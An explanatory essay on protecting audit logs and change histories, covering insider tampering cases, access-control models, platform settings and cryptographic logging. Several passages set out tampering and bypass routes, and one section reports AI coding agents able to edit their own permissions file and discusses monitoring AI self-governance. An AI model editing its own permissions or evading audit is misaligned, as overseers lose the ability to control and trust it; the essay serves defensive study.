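# Where the chain of audit ends: outside witnesses and systems that audit their own change history

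## Why does protecting a record lead to a chain of protectors?

A change history is the record of who changed what in a computer system, when, and with whose approval. Auditors read it to check that people followed the rules, and investigators read it after a theft. It is useful only if nobody has secretly rewritten it, so organisations limit who can change it. That limit is itself a computer setting that somebody can change. Restricting that person takes another setting, which another person can change. This chain of protectors has to end somewhere, and the record is only as reliable as the last person or system in it.

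A log is a file to which a system adds a line whenever something of interest happens. An administrator runs a system and so has powers over it that ordinary users lack. Access control is the set of checks that decide which people and programs may do what to which data. The National Computer Security Center, which set US government standards for secure computers, defined an audit as the "independent review and examination of system records and activities" in *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (1987). Much of the trouble the Center had with audits came from the requirement that they be independent.

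### A payments company with four layers

A payments company might run software that deploys changes to itself. When an engineer submits a new version, the running program looks for the engineer's name in a file. If the name is there, the program replaces itself with the new version and adds a line to a log. Several layers sit above the program, each a set of permissions or rules that determines who may change the things beneath it.

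| Layer | In the payments company | What control of it allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program that moves the money | Changing where the money goes |
| 1 | The file listing who may deploy | Putting a new version of the program in place |
| 2 | The rule on who may edit that file | Adding anyone to the list |
| 3 | The owner of the cloud account, meaning the rented computers on which everything runs | Switching off the rule, replacing the program, deleting the log |

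An engineer who can edit the layer 1 file on her own can steal without help. She could add a spare account to the list, use it to deploy a version that diverts a cent from every payment, then restore the clean version a month later and remove the account. The layer 2 rule is meant to prevent this by requiring a second person to approve each edit. But the cloud account's owner can switch that rule off for ten minutes, switch it back on, and delete the log lines covering those minutes, because the log is stored in the same account. Whoever controls a layer can undo everything beneath it and can usually edit the record of doing so.

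Real companies work much like this. GitHub, a service for storing code and managing changes to it, lets a project keep a file called CODEOWNERS that lists who is responsible for which parts of the code. Anyone with permission to write to the project can edit the file, so for full protection GitHub's *About code owners* recommends naming an owner for the CODEOWNERS file itself. This adds layer 2 on top of layer 1. A separate setting, called a branch protection rule, can require owners to approve changes. By default, such rules do not apply to the project's administrators, according to GitHub's *About protected branches*. A company can extend the rules to administrators, but administrators manage that setting too. Another setting allows "force pushes", which can remove earlier changes from the project's history. It is off by default on protected branches.

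### When the administrator is the thief

Nickolas Sharp, a senior developer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, had roughly the powers of layer 3. In December 2020 he used his administrative access to download gigabytes of confidential data, according to the Justice Department's *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* (2023). He changed the company's log retention policies, and he renamed session files so that colleagues would appear responsible. The company then put him on the team repairing the damage, and while on it he sent the company an anonymous demand for 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million.

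Sharp had hidden his internet address behind a commercial masking service, but the Justice Department said a brief internet outage at his home unmasked it. When the connection came back, a log recorded his home internet address while he was copying the company's code, and that entry led investigators to him, as The Record reported in *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. The logs helped catch an administrator who had tampered with them, but only because one entry survived, which is not a reliable safeguard.

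*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US government's main catalogue of security controls. One entry, which CSF Tools reproduces in *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users*, warns that people with privileged access who are themselves under audit may inhibit the auditing or modify its records. Its remedy is to let only some privileged users manage the logging. This reduces the number of people who could interfere with the audit, but those who manage the logging still could.

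Decades earlier, the National Computer Security Center had listed the same danger under "unavoidable security risks". An administrator could stop the auditing, corrupt files for personal benefit, or log in as somebody else. The Center suggested background checks, watching administrators for odd behaviour, and giving the audit to someone other than the person who runs the system. It also suggested letting one person turn auditing off and only another turn it back on, so that nobody could do both around a crime. This helps because a thief acting alone would have to leave auditing off, and a colleague could notice. But whoever assigns the two roles could give both to one person.

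Cryptography has the same problem. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data change at all. Someone with a secret key can compute a digital signature from data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Older NIST wording, which STIG Viewer reproduces, gives signed hashes as an example of how to protect audit records, with the organisation distributing the public key and keeping the secret key confidential. Suppose the payments company stores an unsigned hash beside its log. The cloud account's owner can delete some lines, compute a new hash and overwrite the old one, so that the hash matches the altered log. A signature prevents this only while the owner cannot use the secret key. If the key is on a computer in the same cloud account, the owner probably can use it. Guarding a small key is easier than guarding a large log, but the company still needs someone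 to do it.

### The regress and its three shapes

When one layer of a system protects another from unauthorised change, we can ask what protects the protecting layer. This chain of protectors could go on for ever only if the system had endlessly many layers. A real system has finitely many, so the chain must either reach a layer that no other layer inside the system protects or loop back to an earlier one. The same three possibilities arise when people ask what justifies a belief, and then what justifies that justification.

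Companies build the first few links of the endless chain, but nobody can build all of it. Adding a layer 4 to the payments company may be worthwhile because a thief must then deceive or bribe one more person, though the same question then applies to layer 4.

The chain can also loop back on itself in an arrangement called self-audit, where the system that makes the changes also keeps and checks the record of them. Suppose the payments company has its own program watch the cloud account and raise an alarm whenever the owner switches off the layer 2 rule. Every layer is then monitored, but the owner can first replace the program with a version that raises no alarm, and then switch off the rule. Giving the program the power to reverse the owner's changes adds another risk, because a single bad deployment at layer 0 can then take over layer 3. When control runs in a circle, someone who controls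 one layer can reach all the others, so a thief can start with whichever is easiest. Self-audit fails against someone who holds one of the layers and understands the circle, but it still catches accidents and careless intruders, which are common enough to make it worth having.

The remaining option is to end the chain at a top layer, which no other layer inside the system protects. An anchor is whatever the top layer depends on outside the system, such as a firm that keeps a copy of the log, the manufacturer of a chip, a group of people who each hold a key, or a second system that somebody else runs.

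An anchor moves trust rather than removing it. If an outside firm keeps a copy of the payments company's log, customers no longer have to take the cloud account owner's word for what the log contained last March. They have to trust instead that the firm stored the copy properly and did not collude with the owner, and the firm has administrators of its own. This is often an improvement, because a false history now requires two organisations to go wrong together. Whether an anchor is needed also depends on who the record is for. A sole proprietor who keeps logs only for her own use may be content to be the top layer herself, but a regulator, or a customer whose money went missing, has no reason to accept the owner as the top layer.

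### The reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Much of the theory of how to build a dependable layer goes back to a US Air Force problem. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it feared that a malicious user would simply reprogram the machine's controls. The consultant James P. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor. Every attempt by a program to reach another program, a piece of data or a device has to pass a check against a list of authorised accesses. One can draw the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might reach, and entries such as "read" or "write". Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

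- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other requirements themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

The last requirement reflects a low opinion of testing systems by attacking them. The Air Force already had "tiger teams" that tried to break into systems, and every known attempt had succeeded. Anderson pointed out that even a failed attempt would have shown only that the system's security was unknown.

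He then compared a commercial system, a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system, with the standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended this confinement while most parts of the operating system were running on the user's behalf. This broke the rule that the checking mechanism must always be invoked. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify. Several penetration exercises had also already shown that the operating system could not protect itself.

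The payments company would fail too. Its check on who may deploy runs inside the program that a deployment replaces, so a new version can leave the check out. Anderson's design would move the check into a small, separate component that the program can't change. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), Anderson insisted that the check apply to the operating system as well as to users' programs.

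Somebody still has to write that component and fill in its list, so Anderson's chain ends outside the machine, with vetted people and checked tools. The compilers, which translate what programmers write into instructions for the computer, had to be certified free of hidden entrances, or else someone had to verify their output independently. People with full security clearances were to produce the critical modules in a secure environment. The permissions came from what he called "an external authority". He expected them to change often, and in the second volume he guessed that the protected core would have to include the programs for updating them. By "tamper-proof" he meant protected against the users and their software, but not against the people who built the mechanism or decided what it should allow.

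The trusted computing base is all of the hardware and software mechanisms that together enforce a system's security policy. "Trusted" here means that the rest of the system has to rely on these parts, whether or not they deserve it. A fault inside the base can defeat the policy entirely, while a fault outside it should leave the policy intact, which is the argument for keeping the base small. According to the National Computer Security Center's glossary, the base's success depends both on its mechanisms and on administrators entering the right settings, such as a user's clearance. The Center required the base to include the software that records events and the switch that turns recording on and off, and to protect the log as well. Ordinary users then cannot access the log, but the log is only as dependable as the base and the people who configure it.

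### Preventing a change and detecting it afterwards

A reference monitor prevents forbidden access, while a log only helps people detect it afterward. The Center's guide says that audit trails are meant to detect and deter, and that they deter only people who know that the auditing exists and that someone uses it. It recommends reviewing the log at least once a week, but notes that a week might be too long.

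A few hours can be too long. On 18 February 2025, a Washington contractor that hosted data for federal agencies fired the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter during an online meeting. Over the next several hours they deleted about 96 databases of government information, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion* (2026), which announced Sohaib's conviction. When it announced the arrests, the department alleged that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, Muneeb asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. A perfect record would have helped to convict the brothers, but the agencies needed backups to restore the databases.

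Anchors still mostly detect tampering rather than prevent it, because detection requires much less of an outsider. To prevent a bad deployment at the payments company, an outside firm would need a veto over deployments. Someone at the firm would have to be available at three in the morning to approve an urgent repair, and a mistake by the firm could halt the business. To detect tampering, the firm only needs to hold something that the cloud account's owner cannot reach. Suppose the company sends the firm a hash of the log every midnight. If the owner later deletes some old lines, anyone who compares the log with the firm's hash will see that they no longer match. This makes the log tamper-evident, meaning that people can discover an alteration even though nothing prevented it. The firm cannot use the hash to restore the missing lines or to identify who removed them.

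This kind of detection also begins only when the data leave the insider's reach. The Center had noticed this limit in write-once devices, on which a computer can record data but not alter them afterward. An intruder could still change entries in the computer's memory before they reached the device, or add false ones. An intruder who stopped the recording would leave a long gap, which the Center treated as a sign of possible compromise, though it warned elsewhere that power cuts and mechanical failures also destroy audit data. A gap is therefore a reason to investigate, but it seldom shows what happened. The midnight hash has the same limit. If the owner writes a false line into the log at noon, the firm receives a hash of a log that already contains it.

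## What makes one layer harder to change than another?

Putting one layer above another helps only if the upper layer is harder to change. If a thief at the payments company needs an accomplice to edit the list of deployers, but can switch off the rule protecting that list without help, the thief will switch off the rule first. Difficulty is easier to judge when it is broken into parts that somebody can check. Otherwise, because "harder" is vague, it is easy to rank layers by how important they sound.

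### Measures of difficulty

The most obvious measure is the number of separate people who must approve a change, because a thief has to deceive or bribe each of them. This can be smaller than the number of accounts involved, since one person may hold two. It can also be far smaller than the number of people listed as approvers. When a file has several code owners on GitHub, approval from any one of them is enough, so if a company lists ten owners, a thief can try all ten and needs to succeed with only one.

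A rule can also delay a change by, say, 48 hours to give other people a chance to object. The delay achieves little if nobody notices the change in time, as can happen over a weekend, or if the person making it can suppress the news. An email to every director is therefore better than a log entry that the cloud account's owner can delete. Requiring physical presence, for instance by keeping a key in an office safe, stops an intruder on another continent but not an employee who knows the combination.

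Reversibility concerns how much harm a change does rather than how hard the change is to make. The company can restore an altered list in a minute, but it may never recover money that has left its accounts. Easy reversal can also help a dishonest owner, who can switch a rule off for ten minutes and then back on. Reversibility helps the company only if some record of the change survives the reversal.

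I would not try to combine these measures into one number, because which layer is harder to change can depend on who is attacking. An intruder who controls three mailboxes can get three emailed approvals more easily than one key in a safe, while a dishonest employee with access to the safe can get the key more easily. One layer is clearly harder to change than another only if it is harder on at least one measure and at least as hard on all the rest.

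### The easiest path

In *Attack Trees* (1999), the security writer Bruce Schneier showed how to calculate the cost of an attack. The attacker's goal sits at the top of a tree, with the ways of reaching it underneath. If any one of several routes would work, the goal costs as much as the cheapest route. If the attacker has to complete several steps, the goal costs the sum of those steps. A layer is therefore only as hard to change as its easiest path, so adding another path can make it easier to change but never harder.

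Suppose the payments company has tightened its controls. Signing in as the cloud account's owner now requires a physical key, kept in a safe that two directors must open together. The running program can read the list of deployers but cannot write to it, so an engineer cannot change the list by deploying a new version. But if the owner loses the key, the cloud provider will send an account recovery link to the owner's mailbox, and any help-desk worker can reset that mailbox's password.

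| Layer | Path | People needed | Waiting time | Who finds out | Physical presence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A listed engineer deploys a new version | 1 | None | Anyone who reads the log | No |
| 1 | An engineer edits the list and a colleague approves | 2 | Until the colleague replies | The colleague | No |
| 2 | The owner signs in with the key and switches off the rule | 3 | Until the office opens | Both directors | Yes |
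| 3 | The owner signs in with the key | 3 | Until the office opens | Both directors | Yes |
| 3 | A help-desk worker resets the mailbox password and recovers the account | 1 | About ten minutes | The owner, on next opening the mailbox | No |

The last row reverses the order. The company meant layer 3 to require three people, but one help-desk worker can take control of it in ten minutes from their desk. Whoever controls layer 3 also controls everything beneath it, so one person is now enough to change layers 1 and 2 as well. The two-person rule on the list still works as designed, but the help-desk worker bypasses it. A layer is only as hard to change as the easiest path to it or to any layer above it.

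The company could require both directors for account recovery too. It could also switch recovery off, but then a lost key might lock everyone out. That risk is part of the wider problem of replacing top-level keys.

Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* gives the "clean source principle" as the general remedy. Under this principle, whatever a protected object depends on for its security must be as trustworthy as the object. Here that covers the mailbox, the help desk and the help desk's computers. In separate guidance, Microsoft warns that attackers bypass isolated defences and attack whichever link is unprotected.

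The weakness of this method is that somebody has to think of every path. A path missing from the table can only make a layer look harder to change than it is, so the table gives an upper limit on the difficulty.

### Biba's rule against upward flow

Another approach is to forbid upward paths altogether instead of searching for them. The best-known model of this kind is named after Kenneth Biba, who described it in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report by the non-profit research organisation MITRE for the US Air Force. Biba's model was meant to prevent sabotage, whereas earlier military models dealt with secrecy. One of the report's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. It can't be secret because many harmless programs need to read it, but hardly anyone should be able to change it because military logistics would depend on it in a national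 emergency.

In the model, every file has an integrity level that reflects the damage an unauthorised change could do. Every running program has a level too, which depends largely on how far the authorities trust its user. The strictest version has three rules:

- A program may read a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's.
- A program may modify a file only if the file's level is no higher than the program's.
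- A program may call on another program only if the other's level is no higher than its own.

Suppose a program reads file A and then writes to file B. The first rule means the program's level is no higher than A's. The second means B's level is no higher than the program's, and so no higher than A's. The same holds if another program reads B and writes to a third file, so information never ends up in a file with a higher level than the file it came from, however long the chain.

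The reading rule is meant to stop indirect attacks. An engineer at the payments company cannot change the cloud account's settings, but she can write a useful maintenance script, and the owner might run it while signed in as owner, giving the script all the owner's powers. Biba treated running a program as a way of reading it, so the rule stops the owner's session from running anything written at a lower level.

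This makes many files unreadable to the most privileged users, and Biba considered two alternatives. Under the "low-water mark" policy, a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the lowest file it has read. A program can then lock itself out of files it needs to modify, and can recover only by starting again. The "ring" policy keeps the ban on writing upward but allows all reading, and leaves each program to check what it reads. That is more convenient, but the owner could again run the engineer's script.

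The proof also assumes that the levels, which come from outside the system, are right. MITRE contrasted these fixed levels with access lists that users can edit, such as those in the Multics operating system. Anyone who could modify a Multics directory could change the access list of everything below it, so a file's access list did not show everyone who could get at the file. The report suggested a tool that would list all the users who might gain access to a given file, in effect an automatic version of the table above.

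### Clark and Wilson's separation of certifying and running

Strict integrity also forbids things a business has to do. A new version of the payments program starts as an engineer's draft and ends up moving customers' money, so every deployment carries information upward. The business needs someone who can promote the draft without letting engineers promote whatever they like.

David Clark and David Wilson published a model for this in 1987, intended for commercial rather than military computing. Users cannot change important data, such as account balances, directly. They can only run approved procedures, each of which must take the data from one valid state to another. A transfer procedure, for example, must subtract from one account exactly what it adds to another. A separate procedure checks that the data are valid. The system keeps a list of which user may run which procedure on which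 data. Every procedure must log enough information for someone to reconstruct what it did.

A procedure that takes input from outside, such as an engineer's draft, must either turn it into valid data or reject it, whatever the input contains. Biba's strict rules lack this controlled way to raise data to a higher integrity level.

The model also separates certifying a procedure from running it. The certifier vouches that the procedure does what it should and is the only person who may change the list of who can run it, but may not run it. At the payments company, a security officer might certify the deployment procedure and keep the list of deployers, while engineers do the deploying. Theft through a spare account would then take two people, because an engineer could not add anyone to the list, and an officer who added an accomplice would still need that person to deploy.

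That count depends on the system identifying its users correctly. If the officer can also create accounts under invented names, one person can do both jobs. The computer can enforce the list, but it can't check whether the certifier read the procedure carefully before approving it.

### Kubernetes, GitHub and Amazon

Kubernetes is software for running programs across a group of computers. An administrator defines roles, which are sets of permissions, and assigns them to users. Anyone able to edit roles could therefore give themselves more permissions unless something stopped them. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes a rule that prevents this by letting users create, change or assign a role only if they already hold every permission in it. An administrator can make exceptions by granting the "escalate" or "bind" permission. Anyone who holds either one has a way to gain more permissions,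 so a list of such ways has to include both.

The rule cannot apply to the first user, who must grant permissions before anyone has any. Kubernetes solves this with a built-in group of superusers, which is the top layer of the cluster's permissions. Its members bypass all role checks, and removing role assignments does not take away their power, according to Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices*.

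A documented path can also reverse this order. The standard "edit" role does not let its holders see or change roles, but it does let them run programs under any service account (an identity meant for software) in their part of the cluster, which gives them that account's access. If one of those accounts can assign powerful roles, an "edit" holder can use it to assign them, despite being barred from even viewing roles. For a similar reason, the read-only "view" role does not let its holders read stored passwords and other secrets.

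The easiest-path rule also applies to older clusters. A company moving from an old permission system to the newer role-based one can run both at once, and the cluster then allows any request that either system allows, so strict new rules don't block requests that the old rules still permit. Permissions can also widen without anyone editing them. If a role covers "all resources" and someone later adds a new type of resource, the role covers the new type too.

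GitHub's list of code owners, which needs an owner of its own, has a similar safeguard. When someone proposes a change to the list, GitHub takes the reviewers from the existing list rather than the proposed one, so a person cannot become a reviewer through the same change they approve.

Small details can still undo this protection. A later line in the list overrides an earlier one, and a line that names no owner lets anyone with write access approve changes to the files it covers. GitHub skips any line that contains a syntax error. It looks for the list in three places, starting with a directory called .github, and uses the first one it finds. If the real list is in one of the other two places and nobody owns .github, someone could add a new list there, and GitHub would use that one instead. For the most security, GitHub recommends putting the list in .github and making the project's owner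 responsible for the list or the whole directory.

Object Lock, a feature of Amazon's storage service, keeps files from being deleted or overwritten for a set period. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can override the lock. They must also add an explicit instruction to the request, but Amazon's web console adds it by default, so this requirement does little to stop an administrator using the console. In compliance mode, no user can delete the file or shorten the period, not even the root user, who has the most power in the account. Users with the right permission can still lengthen the period.

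But closing the account still deletes the data. How much this matters depends on what else the account holds. If the payments company keeps its log in the account that runs the business, closing that account would stop every payment, and everyone would notice. Keeping the log in a separate account is otherwise a sensible precaution, but closing that account would destroy little besides the log.

An Object Lock "legal hold" has no expiry date, but anyone with permission to place one can also remove it, so it is not necessarily stricter than a fixed period. The lock also protects only a particular version of a file. A user can add a new version, or a marker that makes the file appear to be gone, while the locked version remains underneath. An auditor who requests the log without specifying a version may get the new one, even though AWS still holds the true record.

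### Layers that change at different speeds

Some AI coding agents have been able to edit the file that holds their own permissions. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* describes a case in GitHub Copilot, which Microsoft patched in August 2025. An agent can also change in ways that no permissions file records, because its instructions and memory steer much of its behaviour.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, argues that the parts of such an agent change at very different speeds, and that the parts easiest for people to inspect are often not the ones that matter most. Tallam calls these parts "layers": the original training, the later training that shapes the model's conduct, a written self-description that the agent may be able to edit, its stored memories, and any further changes to its weights (the numbers in the model that determine its output). The term does not refer to sets of permissions here.

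Tallam gives each part four scores between 0 and 1 and combines them into a measure of how hard it is to govern:

load = (speed of change × influence on behaviour × (1 − reversibility)) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

| Part of the agent | Speed | Influence | Reversibility | Visibility | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Later training | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
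| Self-description | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Memory | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Further weight changes | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The self-description changes fastest but has the lowest load, because people can read it and restore an earlier version. Tallam's scores are examples rather than measurements, so the ranking illustrates the argument but is not evidence for it.

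In practice, undoing a visible change may leave its effects in place. Similarly, when the payments company removes a spare account from its list of deployers, the program that somebody deployed with that account remains. Tallam concludes that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing, and should examine both individual edits and how the agent's behaviour has drifted over time.

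Tallam tested part of this in a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. The agent's self-description first told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one telling it to be brief and decisive, and the agent built up memories from users who asked for speed. Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers to five workplace problems, such as whether to release a barely tested software fix. On a scale from 1 to 7 for decisiveness, the agent scored 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new description and memories, and 5.4 after the original description was restored. About 68% of the shift, or 3.4 points out of 5, remained.

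Tallam calls the result preliminary because it covers one family of models and a handful of tasks. The experiment did not change the model's weights, so it does not test the part with the highest load. I also doubt it shows that the edited self-description had a lasting effect. The users had told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, and those requests alone might have made it more decisive. Tallam did not test the requests without the edit.

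## What can a system prove about its own change history?

A computer cannot prove that its records are genuine if the person who might have altered them also controls the computer. It can prove narrower claims, and cryptographers have worked out fairly precisely which ones. Most of their methods start from the hash chain, in which each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash.

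### A chain of four entries

Suppose the payments company's log records which account made each deployment. Account 47 is the spare account that a thief used to install the version diverting a cent from every payment, and the cloud account's owner wants to hide it. To keep the arithmetic short, let each entry's hash be the last three digits of

(previous hash + account number) × 37

with 0 as the previous hash for the first entry.

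| Entry | True account | Original hash | Account after tampering | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 444 | 12 | 444 |
| 2 | 47 | 167 | 12 | 872 |
| 3 | 12 | 623 | 12 | 708 |
| 4 | 30 | 161 | 30 | 306 |

If the owner changes 47 to 12 and nothing else, an auditor who repeats the sum for entry 2 gets 872, while the log still has 167, so the chain breaks there. Replacing 167 with 872 only moves the break to entry 3, where the sum now gives 708 and the log has 623. But the owner can recompute entries 3 and 4 as well. Every sum then comes out right, and an auditor who has only the log cannot tell the false chain from the true one.

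Three digits are too few for real use. Account 1047 produces the same hash as account 47, so the owner could swap one for the other without breaking the chain. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit numbers, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same result. This makes the swap impractical, but the owner can still change an entry and recompute every hash that follows. An ordinary laptop computes millions of these hashes a second, so rewriting even a long log is quick.

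The chain makes the last hash depend on every entry in the log. A customer who wrote down the earlier hash, 161, will notice that the log now ends in 306. If nobody outside kept the number, the chain shows only that the log is consistent with itself. That check still exposes a disk error, a careless edit, or a change by an intruder who doesn't know about the chain.

### Rewriting history in Git

Git, the program that most software developers use to track changes to code, keeps a chain of this kind. Each saved change, or commit, contains an author's name, a date, a message, the identifier of the previous commit and a hash of the project's files. The commit's own identifier is a hash of all of these, so altering an old commit changes its identifier and the identifier of every commit after it.

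Git comes with tools for rewriting history, because developers often have good reasons to do it, such as removing a password committed by mistake. The tools build a new chain from the altered commit onward. A branch is only a name that points to the latest commit, so anyone allowed to overwrite the branch on the shared server can point it to the new chain. This is the "force push" that GitHub blocks by default on protected branches. The new chain passes every check that the old one passed. Names and dates don't reveal the change, since Git accepts whatever the developer's computer supplies, and the person rewriting the history can copy the originals. Developers can sign their commits with secret keys, which a forger would need to reproduce the signatures, but a missing signature is a warning only if the project requires signatures.

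Other developers' copies usually reveal the rewriting. Each developer normally keeps the full history on their own computer, and Git reports a "forced update" when the server's version no longer continues theirs. Much of Git's reputation for being tamper-evident depends on these copies, though the developers who hold them never intended to act as witnesses. An engineer who joins the payments company after the rewriting and downloads the project will see only the new chain.

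### Erasing the key after each entry

The owner could recompute the chain because this required no secret. A message authentication code is a kind of hash that depends on a secret key, so only someone with the key can compute it. Like a signing key, it offers no protection once an intruder has the key. In 1997 Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed continually replacing the key and destroying the old ones, an approach known as forward-secure logging. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines a similar idea with a hash chain.

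In their scheme the logging computer starts with a secret key, A₁, and a trusted machine elsewhere has a copy. Leaving aside the encryption, the computer handles entry number *j* as follows:

1. It computes the chain hash, Yⱼ = hash(Yⱼ₋₁, entry *j*).
2. It computes the authentication code, Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), and stores the hash and the code beside the entry.
3. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = hash(Aⱼ), and erases Aⱼ.

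A hash is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 finds A₁₀₁ and can compute every later key, but cannot recover A₁₀₀ or any earlier one. Altering entry 47 would require a new code made with A₄₇, which no longer exists on that computer. The trusted machine can still check the code because it can compute every key from A₁. Schneier and Kelsey also encrypted each entry with a key derived from Aⱼ, so the intruder cannot read the old entries either. However, an intruder who arrives in the brief interval before the computer replaces the key can still alter the latest entry.

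Entries written after the break-in have no protection. The computer will record whatever the intruder wants, with valid codes, and Schneier and Kelsey point out that no security measure can change this. Cryptography also can't stop someone from deleting a log. Preventing that takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout. They also say that a computer with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted machine doesn't need their scheme, since it can send each entry there at once. The scheme is for devices that connect only now and then, such as an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer. The more often the designers expect break-ins, the more often the device should send its log.

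An insider may have control from the start, so there may be no period before the break-in. The payments company's cloud account owner controlled the logging computer on the day it was set up and could have copied A₁ then. With A₁, the owner can rewrite the entire log and give every entry a valid code. A backup that includes the current key can cause the same problem, because the computer will later erase its own copy but not the one in the backup. Forward-secure logging works against people who take over a system that was uncompromised until then. Even in that case, the proof depends on the trusted machine, so the system does not prove its history unaided.

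### The cut-off tail

An intruder often most wants to remove the last few log entries before the break-in, because they may show how it happened. If the intruder deletes entries 96 to 100 from a log of 100, the remaining 95 are genuine and their codes are all valid, so checking those codes doesn't reveal the deletion. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack and argue that it defeats both the Bellare–Yee and the Schneier–Kelsey schemes.

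Schneier and Kelsey had expected the trusted machine to notice deletions when the two machines next communicated. The intruder cannot add a new entry 96 to the shortened log without the erased key A₉₆, so the log has to stop at 95. But Ma and Tsudik reply that the trusted machine would have to know how many entries to expect. Most systems write an entry when something happens, not at fixed intervals, so a log that stops at 95 could mean that nothing happened after entry 95. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme does protect a log that the computer has finished, though most logs that matter during a break-in are still open. To finish a log, the computer writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot forge an earlier ending.

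Ma and Tsudik also found a problem with a shortcut for checking the log. Schneier and Kelsey let an auditor download the log and ask the trusted machine to check only the newest code, because the newest chain hash covers everything before it. An intruder who breaks in after entry 100 can alter entry 90, recompute the chain hashes from there, and add an entry 101 with a valid code, which passes the check. The codes on entries 90 to 100 are now wrong, but the auditor unknowingly relies on a false record until the trusted machine receives the whole log and checks each code.

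Their remedy for truncation is to merge each new code into a single running code and erase the separate ones. To drop the last five entries, the intruder would need the running code from just after entry 95, which the computer has already overwritten. The intruder can still delete the whole log, but the trusted machine has a record that one should exist. A failed check shows that at least one entry is wrong, but not which one.

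### The case for self-audit and the case against it

Self-audit is weak against deliberate attacks like these but good at catching accidents, because the program making a change already has the requester's identity, the file's previous contents and the rule that allowed the change. Recording this information takes almost no extra work, and the program can check the rule before the change takes effect. An outside auditor who visits once a quarter will see only a sample of the same information, weeks after the changes were made.

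Rahul Chandel, an engineer who has worked at Coinbase and Twilio, argues in Communications of the ACM's *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves* that manual review is too slow. Chandel's team ran a service that sent two million confirmations, regulatory notices and alerts a second across 47 markets, while each new algorithm triggered weeks of legal and compliance review. Chandel wants companies to build the rules into the system, so that it blocks a deployment that fails a legal check, quarantines a suspicious payment and corrects violations before they spread. Chandel says such systems have handled billions in value more reliably and traceably than manual review did, but the article gives no figures for the comparison.

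*The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* (Sawaf, 2026) argues that a system cannot govern itself. Part of the argument is about the meaning of words. In Sawaf's view, a football team that officiates its own match is not refereeing at all. One can accept this and still prefer a system that reports its own violations to one that doesn't.

Sawaf's argument about errors is more persuasive. Self-checking can be reliable if the checker is clearly independent of what it checks, as a thermostat is of a room, or if the two fail for unrelated reasons. Sawaf holds that an AI system judging its own behaviour meets neither condition, because whatever corrupts the behaviour also corrupts the judgement. Even if the internal check were perfect, outsiders could not independently confirm that.

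Sawaf's conclusion is too strong as a general claim about systems that check themselves. A typing error in the code that moves money need not affect the code that checks the totals, even if both run on one machine. Forward-secure logging is a different kind of counterexample, because the old entries remain checkable after an intruder has taken over the whole computer, but it relies on a key kept on a second machine. Sawaf's conclusion does hold against someone who controls everything the system runs on.

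A reader who commented on Chandel's article made a similar objection, comparing the idea to corporations writing and enforcing their own laws. Chandel replied with a much narrower proposal, in which people would write the rules, the software would apply them to routine matters such as fraud detection, and hard cases would go to a person. Every decision would go into an "immutable, auditable log". Chandel does not explain who would keep this log. This matters because if the system keeps it, whoever controls the system can rewrite it, including its hash chain.

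If someone else kept the record, the two positions would be fairly close. Sawaf also thinks periodic audits are too slow for AI, and proposes a checker that sits between an AI system and its users and examines every request and response as it passes. The difference is that the checker would answer to a body other than the system's operator. That body would also need checking, which is why Sawaf wants the checker's decisions to be open to inspection.

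### DigiNotar's missing list

A web browser confirms that it has reached the real Google by checking a certificate, a statement signed by a company that browsers trust to issue certificates. In 2011 any of these companies could issue a certificate for almost any website. One of them was DigiNotar, a Dutch company whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder entered its network in June 2011 and began issuing false certificates from its servers in July.

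On 19 July, DigiNotar's own daily audit found certificates that matched nothing in the company's administrative records, and DigiNotar revoked them. The company did not tell the public or the browser makers, and it had missed a certificate covering Google's sites. In late August a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had its own list of the issuers allowed to certify Google's sites. Investigators from the Dutch security firm Fox-IT later counted about 300,000 internet addresses whose users had probably encountered the false certificate, nearly all of them in Iran. Whoever held the certificate could have read those users' email.

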